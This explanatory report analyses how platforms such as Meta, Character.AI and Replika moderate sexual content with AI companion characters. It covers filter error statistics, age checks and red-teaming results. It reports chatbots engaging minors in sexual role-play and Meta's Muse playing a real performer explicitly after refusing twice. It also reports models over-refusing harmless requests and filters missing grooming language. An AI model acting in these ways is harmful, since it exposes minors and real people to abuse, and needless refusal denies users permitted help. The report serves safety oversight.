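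Qwen3Guard did nearly perfectly in two tests and poorly in a third. Length alone doesn't explain the difference, since one of the good results came from multi-turn conversations. The subject probably matters more. Filters learn to recognise text that is harmful by itself, but harm between companions often depends on who the characters are and what they have already said. A platform would need to know how the same filter handles the same sexual content as a single message and at the end of a long romance, and no published test has compared the two.

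A filter can also monitor the relationship between user and character rather than individual messages. *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (2025) tested one such filter, SHIELD, on 498 conversations. It wrongly flagged 5.1% of the acceptable conversations and caught 59.4% of the concerning ones, which reduced the share with concerning content from 12.9% to 5.2%.

### A 99% filter over fifty messages

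A filter that catches 99% of violating messages, which is better than any measured above, would still miss at least one in about 40% of conversations that contain 50 such messages, assuming its errors are independent. The chance of catching all 50 is 0.99^50, or about 60.5%.

Errors are unlikely to be independent, though. If a filter misinterprets a slang term or a fictional setting, it will probably fail on the next message for the same reason. A hypothetical filter could catch 99.8% of violations in 98% of conversations but only 60% in the 2% that use unfamiliar language, and still catch 99% overall. In the extreme case, a filter with the same overall rate would catch every violation in 99% of conversations and none in the rest.

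| How the errors fall | Conversations with at least one miss | Average misses in those conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 39.5% | 1.3 |
| Mostly in 2% of conversations | 11.3% | 4.4 |
| All in 1% of conversations | 1% | 50 |

The filter misses the same number of messages in every row, about one in a hundred. When the errors cluster, fewer users see a violation, but some see a great many. The users who see the most may well be the ones the platform most wants to protect, or to stop, because people who regularly have sexual conversations with characters will share a vocabulary outsiders don't know.

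*CompanionSafe* suggests that real failures cluster. If every reply had independently carried the same 9.8% risk of failure as the first, about 51% of seven-turn conversations would have included a failure, but only 28% did.

A platform could end a conversation at the first flag instead of blocking single messages. Even a weak filter would then stop most long violations, since one that catches 69% of violating messages has only a 3% chance of missing three in a row if its errors are independent. But false alarms accumulate in the same way. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of acceptable messages would end about 40% of innocent fifty-message conversations. At Llama Guard 4's 11% false-alarm rate for English, it would end nearly all of them.

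### The same model as a company assistant

The Meta AI assistant and a user-made character can share a base model, refusals and filters. The character is probably still harder to control, partly because nobody knows who wrote it. Meta's staff write the assistant's instructions, while a character's maker may be careless, 14 years old or trying to get around the rules.

The company also can't test user-made characters nearly as thoroughly as its own assistant. It can run the assistant's single set of instructions through thousands of trial conversations before release, and again whenever it changes the base model. Doing the same for millions of characters would require billions of conversations.

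Finally, a character's persona can conflict with the platform's rule. If a user flirts with a character written as a devoted girlfriend, flirting back fits the role better than changing the subject, whereas a homework assistant can change the subject and still follow its instructions.

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) partly supports the comparison. It used simulated users in crisis to test three Character.AI characters (a friend, a therapist and a bully) and the companion app Replika against general assistants. Once the simulated users were making plans, the characters and Replika gave seriously harmful responses in 70% to 100% of trials, depending on the user. Gemini, GPT and Claude did so less often, but Grok, also a general assistant, did so in every trial. The systems run on different base models, so the study can't separate the effect of being a character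 from the effect of the underlying model.

Other tests show that assistants fail too. Meta AI took part in sexual role-play with registered teen accounts when The Wall Street Journal tested it. Rodriguez and colleagues found that ordinary GPT-4 usually broke the rules on the same requests as the custom versions.

The clearest recent example involves Muse, Meta's agent for adults. In November 2026, Cole reported in 404 Media on a test of Muse by the performer Vanniall, whose fans had told her they practised talking to her with chatbots. Vanniall posed as a fan preparing to meet her at a convention and asked Muse what Vanniall was like. Muse summarised her public persona, including her criticism of Meta and her struggle to get AI-made fakes of herself taken down, and then agreed to play her.

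Muse twice refused to portray Vanniall as someone who would agree to anything, but it then took part in an explicit role-play and escalated every advance. The scene drew on a real incident at a convention, where a fan grabbed her and tried to pull her away after she had said no.

Nobody had published a Vanniall character. The user supplied the role during the conversation, so there was no form to review and no maker to ban. Even good pre-publication review could not have prevented this. A refusal by the base model or a filter that could detect that the conversation was about a real person could have prevented it.

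User-made characters still add to the risk. Vanniall had to invent the scenario and keep going after two refusals, which most people who use Muse to sort their email will never do. On AI Studio, one person could write a seductive character that thousands of strangers could then open. The base model determines much of what can happen in either product, but published characters expose people to sexual content they did less to elicit.

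### What users lose when a platform tightens its controls

Replika, a companion app released in 2017, had 10 million users by January 2023. Free users got a "friend", while paying subscribers could have a "partner" or "spouse". In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority barred the company from using Italians' data, citing risks to emotionally vulnerable people and the exposure of minors to sexual conversation. Within days, Replika removed erotic role-play.

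The users revolted. Eugenia Kuyda, the company's founder, said that Replika was never intended for erotic conversation, and users answered that its sexually suggestive advertising had brought people to the app. The company could change its mind about a feature, but its advertising made it harder to claim that customers had misunderstood the product.

Replika's representatives said that explicit chats made up only 5% of conversations at the time, but 60% of paying users said they had a romantic relationship with their chatbot. Such a relationship needn't be sexual, but its prevalence helps explain why a change to a small share of conversations upset so many people. A sudden refusal can feel like rejection to someone who thinks of the chatbot as a partner, even if most of their chats weren't sexual.

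By late March 2023 the company had restored erotic role-play for people who had joined before February. This respected existing customers' expectations and spared new ones a similar loss later. It did little to address the regulator's concern for minors, because a user's join date does not indicate their age.

Character.AI went through a milder version of this in December 2024, while facing several lawsuits. It introduced a separate model for users under 18 and filters on both users' messages and characters' replies, and it deleted characters it had identified as breaking its rules. Some users complained that the remaining characters were too restricted and had lost their personality. Similar complaints had already led Lore to build Chub.

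The complaint about personality may have some basis. In experiments by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, models refused dangerous questions more often as they became less like their characters. In interview-style conversations, they also refused harmless questions more often. By the end of one such conversation, a model playing a witch refused to help stage a massacre for a television show, a request it had answered at the start.

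Strict filters make the same kind of mistake. *AICompanionBench* (2026) had 20 models classify real Replika conversations and found that they wrongly labeled 3% to 90% of the safe ones as harmful, depending on the model. The worst, Mistral-medium-3, flagged 417 of 465 safe conversations. In one harmless role-play, the chatbot wrote "panic sets in", and some models classified it as physical aggression.

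## Keeping minors away from sexual characters

Stricter filters limit what all users can do if they apply to everyone. A platform that wants to allow romantic role-play for adults can apply them only to minors, but it then has to know which users are minors.

A 14-year-old may open a seductive character written for adults, and an adult may open a character that poses as a 14-year-old. These problems are easy to confuse, partly because the same newspaper investigation found both, but they need different safeguards. An age check can stop the teenager but not the adult, who is telling the truth about his age.

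### What an age check can't fix

The restriction that Zuckerberg approved in late 2024 concerned only teenagers' access. The Wall Street Journal found that adults could still use sexualised schoolchild characters, which even perfect age checks would not have prevented. Only rules about the characters themselves, enforced through review, refusals and filters, can address that problem.

The two problems overlap when someone on an adult account claims to be a child. Suppose a user who has been flirting with Bruno the baker mentions that she is 15. Either a minor gave a false date of birth or an adult is acting out a scene with a child in it. The romance should stop in both cases, so the platform doesn't need to find out which is true. Acting on the remark also intrudes little on the user's privacy, since she volunteered it. In the Journal's last round of tests, Meta AI often failed to act on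 such remarks.

### How many teenagers use AI companions

A Common Sense Media survey found that more than 70% of American teenagers have used AI companions and half use them regularly, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune (2025).

The survey did not measure sexual conversations, and it wasn't specific to Meta. A companion can be a friend or someone to practise a difficult conversation with. But there are enough regular users that even a small proportion having sexual conversations would matter. At a hypothetical rate of one in fifty, ten of the school's regular users would have had a sexual conversation with a character.

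Researchers know much less about what such conversations do to teenagers. Lauren Girouard-Hallam, who studies children and technology at the University of Michigan, told the Journal that it was too early to say much about how chatbots might help or harm a child's development. But she pointed to studies showing that children's bonds with cartoon characters and smart speakers can become unhealthy, especially where love is involved. Platforms have had to write rules for teenagers without good evidence of the harm, which is a reason for caution but makes it hard to say how much is enough.

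### Meta's restrictions, from late 2024 to January 2026

Published accounts of what Meta did seem to contradict each other, mostly because the restrictions they describe covered different chatbots.

Meta's late-2024 decision barred registered teen accounts from user-made characters but not from Meta AI, its own assistant. The Journal's testers therefore still got sexual role-play from Meta AI on 13-year-olds' accounts, until Meta restricted it in response to their findings.

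On 29 April 2025, three days after the Journal's article appeared, 404 Media found the AI Studio page blocked for minors' accounts. Its tests showed that the block was in place by that morning, but not when it took effect. Meta did not immediately answer a question about the block, so it could have been new or several months old.

In August 2025 Meta told reporters that it would limit teenagers to "a select group of AI characters for now". Engadget's *Meta is re-training its AI so it won't discuss self-harm* describes the change as stopping teenagers from reaching user-made characters that might have inappropriate conversations. MediaPost's *Meta Responds To Child Safety Concerns With AI Chatbot Training* gives "Step Mom" and "Russian Girl" as examples of characters that would now be off limits. Meta should not have needed this new limit if it had barred teen accounts from all user-made characters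 eight months earlier.

The most likely explanation is that the earlier block had gaps. The Journal noted that people could reach user-made characters through Meta's messaging features as well as through AI Studio, but the block 404 Media found applied only to the AI Studio page. After Meta's first fixes, Common Sense Media's testers used teen accounts and found AI companions mixed in with real people in Instagram's direct messages. Common Sense Media described some of these companions as user-made, but the ones it named, "Big sis Billie" and "Older bro Zach", were Meta's own characters, which the late-2024 decision had never covered.

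The same assessment shows why a restricted model is a weaker safeguard than keeping teenagers out. Role-play about drugs sometimes turned sexual, and characters sent sexualised pictures of themselves to teen accounts. The filters also missed a description of a teacher grooming a pupil, apparently because it lacked the explicit words that normally trigger them. A filter tuned to explicit language will be worst at detecting the early stages of abuse, when a warning would help most.

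In October 2025, *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (Mosseri and Wang, 2025) described the remaining characters as focused on subjects like education, sports and hobbies. Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, promised that parents would be able to block individual characters, turn off one-on-one chats with all of them, and see what topics their children discussed. Parents would not be able to turn off Meta AI, although staff had asked for a way to do that in early 2024, during the internal dispute over parental controls.

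The controls for characters were due to start in early 2026. On 23 January, before they arrived, Meta announced in an update to the same post that teenagers worldwide would lose access to all existing AI characters in the coming weeks. The ban covered accounts with a teenager's date of birth and accounts whose owners claimed to be adults but whom Meta's software flagged as suspected teenagers.

Meta said it made this change because it was building a new version of its characters and wanted the parental controls to apply to that version. Oreskovic pointed out that the announcement came days before a trial over child safety in New Mexico. The timing suggests the trial may have influenced the decision, but Meta's explanation could still be true. The measure was much stronger than the one announced in October because it protected teenagers whose parents had never opened the settings.

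### What teenagers can reach now

Teenagers can chat with Meta AI but not with AI characters, according to *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*, a Meta help page for supervising parents. Meta has removed the links to AI Studio from teenagers' accounts. It doesn't appear to have released the new characters it mentioned in January, and adults can no longer create characters either.

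Meta AI is supposed to refuse romantic and sexual conversations with teenagers. By default, it follows guidelines inspired by films rated suitable for ages 13 and up. Parents can choose a stricter setting, Limited Content, in which it declines a wider range of requests, as Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026) explains.

These protections all depend on Meta knowing that the user is a teenager. If a 15-year-old registered as a 22-year-old and the software hasn't detected it, she can still open the remaining user-made characters. Her parents may also see nothing, because the supervision tools come with teen accounts.

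### What parents can see

Since April 2026, parents who supervise a teen account have been able to see the topics their child raised with Meta AI over the previous seven days. A topic appears even if the assistant declined to answer, according to Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026). The tool first covered Facebook, Messenger and Instagram in five countries. Hutchinson's *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (2026) reports that the company began extending it to the separate Meta AI app on 5 October. MediaPost's *Meta Expands AI Parental Supervision Tools Amid Mounting Safety Concerns* (2026) describes that expansion as global.

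Parents don't see the messages, which protects the teenager's privacy but makes the list a poor way to notice sexual conversations. According to the help page, "Writing" covers academic, creative, personal, professional and romantic writing, and Meta displays every sub-topic when a teenager has raised any one of them. A parent therefore sees the same entry whether the child wanted help with a history essay or asked for a love scene. "Relationships" also combines friendships, couples and interactions with AI. The teenager can see the list too, so Meta presents it as a way to start a conversation rather than as surveillance.

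In July 2026 Meta began alerting supervising parents when a teenager's chat suggests a risk of suicide or self-harm. Software flags the chat, and a person reviews it before Meta sends the alert. Later that year Meta added alerts for repeated searches for self-harm content on Facebook, according to *Meta will now alert parents if teens 'repeatedly' search for self-harm content* (Bell, 2026).

Meta has announced no such alert for attempts at sexual role-play. It could presumably build one, since it already has software and people checking chats for signs of self-harm. But while a teenager at risk of suicide may need an adult to step in right away, one who asked a chatbot an awkward question about sex probably doesn't, and an alert could expose a gay teenager to hostile parents. It seems more proportionate for the model to refuse and suggest somewhere better to ask.

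Josh Golin, director of the campaign group Fairplay, objected to the whole approach. In Fairplay's *Statement on Meta Allowing Parents to See Topics Their Teens Ask* (2026), he said Meta was "once again putting the burden on parents" instead of building a safe product. He is right that supervision helps only families who use it. Meta announced that the number of supervised teenagers in the United States had more than doubled in a year, but didn't give the number in its announcement. The criticism applies more to Meta AI than to user-made characters, because Meta had already closed those to teenagers without asking parents to do anything.

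### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat

Character.AI reached a similar position. It gave under-18s a separate, more restricted model in December 2024, but later decided that this wasn't enough. On 29 October 2025, after several lawsuits, it announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November, according to *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025).

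Until the cutoff, minors could chat for up to two hours a day. Afterwards they could still make images, within limits, and reread their old conversations, as EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push* reports. Character AI also gave them a new format called Stories, which Synnistry's *Character AI Bans Open Chats for Teen Users* compares to a choose-your-own-adventure book. Someone who picks from a few options has much less chance to steer a scene towards sex than someone who can type anything.

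Meta was able to keep teenagers on its assistant after closing its characters to them. Character.AI's main product was talking to characters, so it had no equivalent to offer, and its ban was a bigger commercial sacrifice.

*Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that child-safety advocates praised the decision, while others questioned how the company would check ages. A year later, there is still no public evidence of the ban's effects. Measuring them would require knowing how many minors stopped using companions altogether, rather than claiming to be adults or moving to another service. A fall in the number of accounts marked as teenagers' could result from any of these. The largest study of Character.AI's catalogue can't show the effects either, because Kieserman and colleagues finished collecting their data before the ban.

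Some teenagers probably moved from Character.AI to other services after the ban. Meta argued in *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) that teenagers restricted on one app go to another. It offered no data, and it had an interest in making this claim because it was calling on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the limits it had just accepted. If the claim holds for AI companions, some of Character.AI's younger users may now be on services with fewer rules, which would reduce the benefit of the ban but not eliminate it.

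### Four ways to establish a user's age

The simplest method is to ask users for their date of birth. This identifies teenagers who answer honestly, but others can get past it in a few seconds by lying. Almost all the errors are minors recorded as adults, because many 13-year-olds have a reason to claim to be 18 and very few adults have a reason to claim to be 13. The privacy objection is mild, but a date of birth is still personal information that advertisers and identity thieves can use.

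Behavioural prediction uses software to guess people's ages from what they do. Developers train it on accounts whose ages they trust, and it learns which habits go with which ages. It then scores every account, and the platform sets a cutoff, as it does for automatic checks on new characters. Meta uses such a system, and so does Character.AI, whose in-house model estimates age from interactions and other data, according to Newser's *Chatbot's 'Very, Very Bold' Move* (2025). EMARKETER reports that the choice of character is one of the clues.

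Companies rarely publish how often these predictions are wrong, and neither the January 2026 notice nor the August 2026 agreement gives an error rate for Meta's predictions. The 12% reported for OpenAI's predictor covers only minors mistaken for adults. Judging its accuracy also requires the rate of adults mistaken for minors, because a system can catch nearly all minors by flagging nearly everyone.

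An average can also hide which users are misjudged. If age-prediction software treats an interest in school stories as a sign of youth, it may classify a teenager who goes straight to romantic characters written for adults as an adult. The software would then be least accurate for the minors who most need to be identified. This is a guess, but a company could check it by measuring errors separately for users of romantic characters.

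The privacy objection to predicting age from behaviour is that the platform has to analyse every user to find the minors. It may use an adult's conversations with a romantic partner character to estimate his age, without his knowing which messages suggested he was a minor.

For face estimation, the user submits a selfie or a short video. Software trained on faces of known age estimates the user's age, and a further check is meant to confirm that a live person is in front of the camera. The software doesn't need to identify the user. But people age at different rates, and an estimate can easily be off by a couple of years, which is a serious problem when the legal boundary falls between 17 and 18. Accuracy can also vary with skin tone, sex and camera quality.

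Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.5 years, an invented figure. The platform can let in anyone who looks 18 or older, or it can leave a margin and let in only people who look 21 or older.

| Actual age | Let in if the cutoff is 18 | Let in if the cutoff is 21 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 5% | 0.3% |
| 17 | 34% | 5% |
| 19 | 66% | 21% |
| 25 | 99.7% | 95% |

The margin keeps out most 17-year-olds, but it also turns away about four in five 19-year-olds, who then need another way to prove their age. Face estimation therefore distinguishes children from middle-aged adults well but works poorly near the age cutoff. The privacy objection is that the image is biometric data, and a user who learns that a company kept her selfie can't change her face as she would a password.

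Checking an identity document is the most precise way to verify age, because the document shows the date of birth. The platform, or a company it hires, tests whether the document looks genuine and usually compares its photograph with a new selfie. The remaining errors come from forgeries, borrowed documents and careless checks. A strict check also excludes adults who have no suitable document.

Identity documents raise the most serious privacy objection because they reveal exactly who the user is. Calli Schroeder has warned that stored Muse chats could be used for blackmail, and that risk is greater if the company also holds a copy of the user's passport. A platform can reduce the risk by having an outside company confirm only that the user is over 18 and then delete the document. The user still has to trust both companies to do what they promised.

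In its August 2026 agreement with more than fifty attorneys general, Meta promised better technology for finding teenagers who give an adult's date of birth. It also argued that app stores should verify age and pass the result to developers. Checking age once per phone would have the advantage of creating fewer copies of people's documents, but it would also move the cost and much of the blame from Meta to Apple and Google. It would not stop a teenager who borrows a parent's phone or opens the service in a web browser.

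### An example with a million accounts

As an invented example, suppose a platform has 1,000,000 accounts whose owners claim to be adults, but 10% of them belong to minors. An age predictor catches 80% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults.

| | Flagged as minors | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 80,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Adults | 45,000 | 855,000 | 900,000 |

The predictor cuts minors from 10% of the accounts with adult access to about 2.3%. But 20,000 minors still have access, and 36% of the people the platform challenges are adults. At the 12% miss rate reported for OpenAI's system, the platform would miss 12,000 minors instead of 20,000. That report gave no figure for adults, so we don't know how many the platform would challenge.

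The platform could then ask the holders of the 125,000 flagged accounts for an identity document. If 5% of the flagged minors get through with a relative's document, 4,000 regain access and the total number of minors with access rises to 24,000. If 20% of the flagged adults have no document or refuse to send one, 9,000 adults lose a service they were entitled to use. Some of those who refuse will be the people a leak would harm most.

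A stricter setting might catch 95% of minors and wrongly flag 20% of adults. It would catch another 15,000 minors and wrongly flag another 135,000 adults, or nine more adults for each additional minor.

Whether that is too many depends on what a flagged user loses. If the platform only switches off sexual role-play, a wrongly flagged adult can keep asking Bruno about bread while she verifies her age, so a predictor that flags users fairly readily is easy to defend. Under the rule Meta has applied since January 2026, she also loses access to Bruno.

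## Finding violations after publication

A character that breaks the rules stays in the catalogue until somebody finds it, however well the platform checks its users' ages. The platform can wait for users to report the character, search for copies of characters it has already removed, or run a classifier over conversations. It will usually find more possible violations than its moderators can check, so it also has to decide which to review first.

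### Why users rarely report

User reports work fairly well for public posts, because thousands of people may see a post and only one has to object. A chat with a character has one human participant. If he asked for the sexual content, he has no reason to complain, and complaining could get a character he likes removed. The people most likely to object, such as a 14-year-old's parents, never see the chat.

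Some users get sexual content they didn't want. In *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about romance with chatbots, many people described unsolicited advances or sudden escalation into explicit material. Others were angry that platforms had tightened their restrictions or deleted user-made characters. But complaining on Reddit doesn't send a character to moderators for review, and people may avoid the subject in public. *Me and My Bot* (2026) found that sexual role-play was the main topic of fewer than 8% of Reddit posts about relationships with AI companions, a figure that doesn't measure how often it happens in private.

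The best public figures on user reports come from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, which required four companion services to answer questions about July to September 2025. According to its *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* (2026), Character.AI confirmed 3,164 user reports about pornography worldwide, or about 34 a day, and 1,527 about child sexual exploitation. The site had 3.5 million daily visitors in early 2024. If traffic was similar in 2025, there was roughly one confirmed pornography report per 100,000 daily visitors. Character.AI's filters may have kept the number down by blocking some of the material. But Nomi, a companion app that lets users customise a companion's preferences and boundaries, received no reports about pornography. It seems more likely that users were satisfied with the sexual content than that there was none.

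Even when someone files a report, the platform can reject it. Dupré (2026), in *Meta Is Refusing to Remove AI-Generated Videos of Coaches*, wrote that people reported AI-made Facebook videos in which coaches touched young athletes inappropriately. Meta decided that the videos did not break its standards, then reversed itself when Futurism asked about them. A moderator can judge public videos like these in seconds, but a report about a character may require reading a long conversation, and the offending part may be hard to find.

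### Why removed characters come back

The maker of a removed character may still have its text. Kieserman and colleagues found that a name and a greeting are enough to create a character on Character.AI, so reposting one takes very little work. Other users who liked the character can also rebuild it from memory.

The simplest defence is to store a fingerprint of the removed text, a short code calculated from its exact characters. This catches exact copies, but changing even one comma produces a different fingerprint. Software can also count how many letters separate two names. "Taylor Swif" is one letter away from the singer's name, so this search would have found it. However, blocking every near match would also wrongly block many characters named "Ella", which is one letter away from "Elsa".

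A better search compares the meanings of character descriptions. A language model turns each description into a long list of numbers, with similar descriptions getting similar lists, and the platform looks for characters whose lists are close to those of removed ones. This can find a character even if its maker has reworded every sentence. It will also find many characters that break no rules, because descriptions of devoted boyfriend characters resemble one another, so a match justifies human review but not deletion by itself.

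Meta describes a related method for catching accounts that impersonate public figures. Its software considers profile details and posting patterns as well as names, and Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* credits AI with an 80% fall in user reports of high-profile impersonation. A similar method for characters would also consider the maker's history. Someone who has already had three sexualised schoolgirl characters removed probably shouldn't get the benefit of the doubt on a fourth.

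AI Studio no longer accepts new characters, which has largely solved this problem there because users cannot repost characters that Meta removes. Nomi limits the problem by not letting users share their characters, so only the person who makes a copy can see it.

### Judging a character by its conversations

A message filter allows or blocks individual replies. A platform can also combine the filter's results across many users to decide whether the character itself is the problem.

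If a classifier wrongly flags 5% of innocent conversations, it should produce about ten flags on 200 innocent conversations with a character such as Bruno the baker. If the errors are independent, the chance of more than 20 flags is roughly one in a thousand. A character with 60 flags out of 200 almost certainly has something unusual about it, even though any single flag might be wrong. But the errors may cluster, for example if the classifier mistakes talk of kneading dough for sexual content, so a person should review the conversations before the platform removes the character.

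The pattern of flags also helps locate the cause. If one user gets flagged with every character he talks to, the platform should investigate the user. If one character gets flagged with hundreds of different people, its persona instructions are the more likely cause. A rise in flags across the whole catalogue on the day of a model update suggests a problem with the base model, and removing characters one at a time would do little to fix it.

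Companies vary widely in how they look for violations. Character.AI told eSafety that it ran classifiers on the output of all its relevant models. Chub used no tools to check outputs and relied on choosing models that it believed were less likely to produce adult content. Chai, another companion app, removed characters from its public feed and default search when its classifiers flagged them as unsuitable for children. This is a useful compromise for doubtful cases, but people who already know where to find a character can still reach it.

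### Which characters to check first

Character.AI had more than 10 million user-made characters, according to *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of its young users. Character.AI told eSafety that in September 2025 it had 37 safety staff, including 16 moderators, 11 of whom were contractors. With about 625,000 characters per moderator, and five minutes per character, each moderator would need about 30 working years to check their share once.

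Meta decides which ordinary posts its reviewers see first based on how severe the possible harm is, how quickly the post is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules. On a character platform, the number of recent conversations is a reasonable substitute for speed of spread. In Kieserman's samples, reviewing one typical popular character would cover as much use as reviewing about 36,000 ordinary ones. Character.AI displays interaction counts publicly, so outsiders could also prioritize characters by use.

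Popularity can't be the only criterion for deciding which characters to review first. A character that sexualises a child deserves attention even if it has three users, but ranking purely by popularity would leave it at the bottom of the queue. Popular characters also need repeated checks, because the model that generates their replies can change.

### The privacy cost

Classifying conversations requires processing some of the most private text people write. A romantic chat can reveal a user's sexual orientation, an affair or a history of abuse, often alongside a real name. Smith (2025) reported in *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* that contract workers who reviewed chatbot conversations to improve Meta's AI saw users' names and other personal details.

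Automatic scanning can still lead to an employee reading a private chat, because people usually check what the software flags. If software scanned ten million innocent conversations with a 5% false-alarm rate, moderators who checked every flag would read 500,000 private chats because of software errors.

A platform can limit how much moderators see of users' private conversations. It can keep only a count of flags for each character and let moderators read conversations only when the count is high. It can remove names and show the character's replies without the user's messages, though the replies will sometimes repeat what the user disclosed. It can also start with conversations that users have reported, since those users have chosen to show them to a moderator. Violations that the user wanted will then go unexamined. There is little reason to examine adult role-play that the rules allow,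 but sexual content involving minors is serious enough to justify scanning without waiting for a report.

Meta has stated that only the user can read a Muse conversation. If so, its staff cannot sample conversations afterwards to look for violations, and the company has to rely on refusals and filters that work during the chat.

### Meta's red-teaming results of June 2025

A platform can also look for failures by provoking them. On 16 February 2026, Damon McCoy, a computer scientist at New York University, presented some of Meta's internal red-teaming results, dated 6 June 2025, at the trial of New Mexico's lawsuit against the company.

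| Subject of the test prompts | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Child sexual exploitation | 66.8% |
| Sex-related crimes, violent crimes and hate | 63.6% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 54.8% |

Meta responded that these tests were the reason it never released the product. Axios' headline, *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026), notes that the product was unreleased. NYU's own announcement, *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*, reports policy violations "up to 67% of the time," and its headline sounds like a judgment on chatbots already in use.

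The answer is reasonable but incomplete. Companies run such tests to find out whether a product is ready, and punishing them for bad results on something they held back would encourage them to test less. But *Meta 'shipped' products without proper testing, expert says in New Mexico trial* (Hughes, 2026) reports that McCoy also told the court that internal documents showed Meta releasing chatbot features without proper testing. Both statements can be true of different products. If the unreleased product shared a base model with characters already public, many of the same prompts might have worked on those too. NYU's *Evidence from CCS Research Center Impacts Landmark Ruling* (2026) reports that the jury later concluded that Meta had misled users about safety.

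The rates measure how often the system failed when testers tried to make it fail, not how often ordinary conversations would have involved child exploitation. If one in 10,000 conversations contained a request as hostile as the test prompts, ten million conversations would include 1,000 such requests. At a 66.8% failure rate, the system would fail in 668 of those conversations, or about 0.007% of the total. A system can therefore do very badly in red-teaming and still have a tiny failure rate in general use, though 668 failures of this kind would still be serious.

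Comparing the three rows is also risky, because the prompts about suicide may have been easier to refuse than the ones about exploitation. Testing a later version on the same prompts would give a better comparison, provided that developers hadn't trained the model on those prompts.

### Contractors who posed as teenagers

The contractors who posed as teenagers to test Meta's rivals worked on a project called Cannes. The company Covalen managed the project, and WIRED revealed it in June 2026. The contractors created accounts with under-18 birthdates, sent prompts and images to the chatbots, and copied the replies into spreadsheets. One round, finished in August 2025, used more than 45,000 prompts, and the work was still going on in April 2026. According to Constantin, WIRED examined one spreadsheet of 3,748 prompts, at least 239 of which concerned sex or romance. Hundreds more concerned suicide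 and self-harm or eating disorders.

The rival companies didn't know that Meta was testing their chatbots. The Decoder's *Meta secretly tested ChatGPT, Gemini, and Character.AI* reports that Character.AI told WIRED the testing broke its terms of service, OpenAI said it was looking into the matter, and Google said it had not approved the tests. Meta called the practice responsible and standard in the industry, and denied training its own models on the replies. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation group Humane Intelligence, disagreed that months of testing through fake children's accounts was standard. *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts* (Ticong, 2026) reports that some former workers worried that sexual prompts involving minors might produce material that was illegal to keep.

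If Meta's chatbot answers a prompt that a competitor's reliably refuses, Meta can't plausibly argue that refusing it is technically impossible. Such comparisons can also rank services on a given set of prompts, if testers send each service the same prompts at about the same time and repeat them, because a chatbot may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time.

Small differences between services could easily be due to chance, such as failure rates of 10% and 15% if each received 239 prompts on sex or romance. A ranking also doesn't show how often real teenagers encounter failures, for the same reason that Meta's red-teaming rates don't. An internal Covalen document called the results "critical datasets for model comparison and compliance", but the documents WIRED saw don't show what Meta did with them.

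According to Ticong, OpenAI bars unsolicited safety testing and Character.AI prohibits misrepresented personas. A journalist or academic who poses as a 13-year-old to check a company's safety promises may therefore break the same rules that Meta's contractors broke.

### What 300 clean conversations prove

To learn how often violations happen in ordinary use, a platform has to label a random sample of conversations. If 1% of the past month's conversations broke the rules, the chance that a random sample of 300 would contain no violations is 0.99^300, or about 5%. Finding none in such a sample therefore rules out rates much above 1% with 95% confidence, but it doesn't rule out lower rates. On a service with ten million conversations a month, a 1% rate would mean 100,000 conversations that break the rules.

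A handy approximation is to divide three by the size of the clean sample.

| Random conversations with no violation found | Highest likely rate (95% confidence) | Violations this allows in 10 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 15,000 | 0.02% | 2,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |

The table's figures hold only if whoever labels the conversations catches every violation. In Meta's tests, Llama Guard 4 caught only 69% of violating English replies. If a classifier with that detection rate flags none of 300 conversations, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 1.4%.

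Platforms can make sampling more efficient by drawing more heavily from content where they expect violations. Meta does this when it estimates how many views of posts include a violation, then adjusts for the uneven sampling and publishes a range. It acknowledges that rare violations still require very large samples.

A platform could apply the method to characters by having software mark 500,000 of the ten million conversations as probably romantic, then having moderators read 1,000 from that group and 1,000 from the rest. If they find 40 violations in the romantic group and none in the other, the best estimate for the romantic group is 20,000 violations. But the other 9.5 million conversations could still contain up to 28,500 more, so most of the remaining uncertainty comes from conversations the software didn't mark.

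### What outsiders would need to see

For outsiders to judge how well a platform controls its characters, it would have to publish at least the following:

- the number of public characters and of conversations with them, with separate figures for registered teen accounts and suspected minors
- the share of conversations that break each rule on sexual content, estimated from a random sample, with the size of the sample and the instructions given to the people labelling it
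- the number of user reports, the share the platform upheld, and the typical time until it removed the character
- how many conversations a removed character had already had, and how often copies reappeared
- how often classifiers miss violations and how often they flag acceptable chats, in each major language
- red-teaming results for each new base model, with enough detail about the prompts to compare versions

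An independent auditor would also need to relabel part of the sample, under strict privacy rules.

Meta publishes some of these measures for ordinary posts. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) estimates that adult nudity and sexual activity made up 0.07% to 0.08% of content views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026. It also puts enforcement precision, a measure of over-enforcement, at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. The report's overview has no figure for AI characters. The nearest substitute is a single figure for teenagers' chats, 0.02%, which Meta gave the press in April 2025.

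These estimates can change because reviewers label content differently, even if users' behaviour stays the same. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes an apparent rise in nudity on Instagram, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, to changes in how the company trained reviewers and organised their work. Estimates of how many characters break a rule about "overly sexual" characters would be at least as sensitive to such changes.

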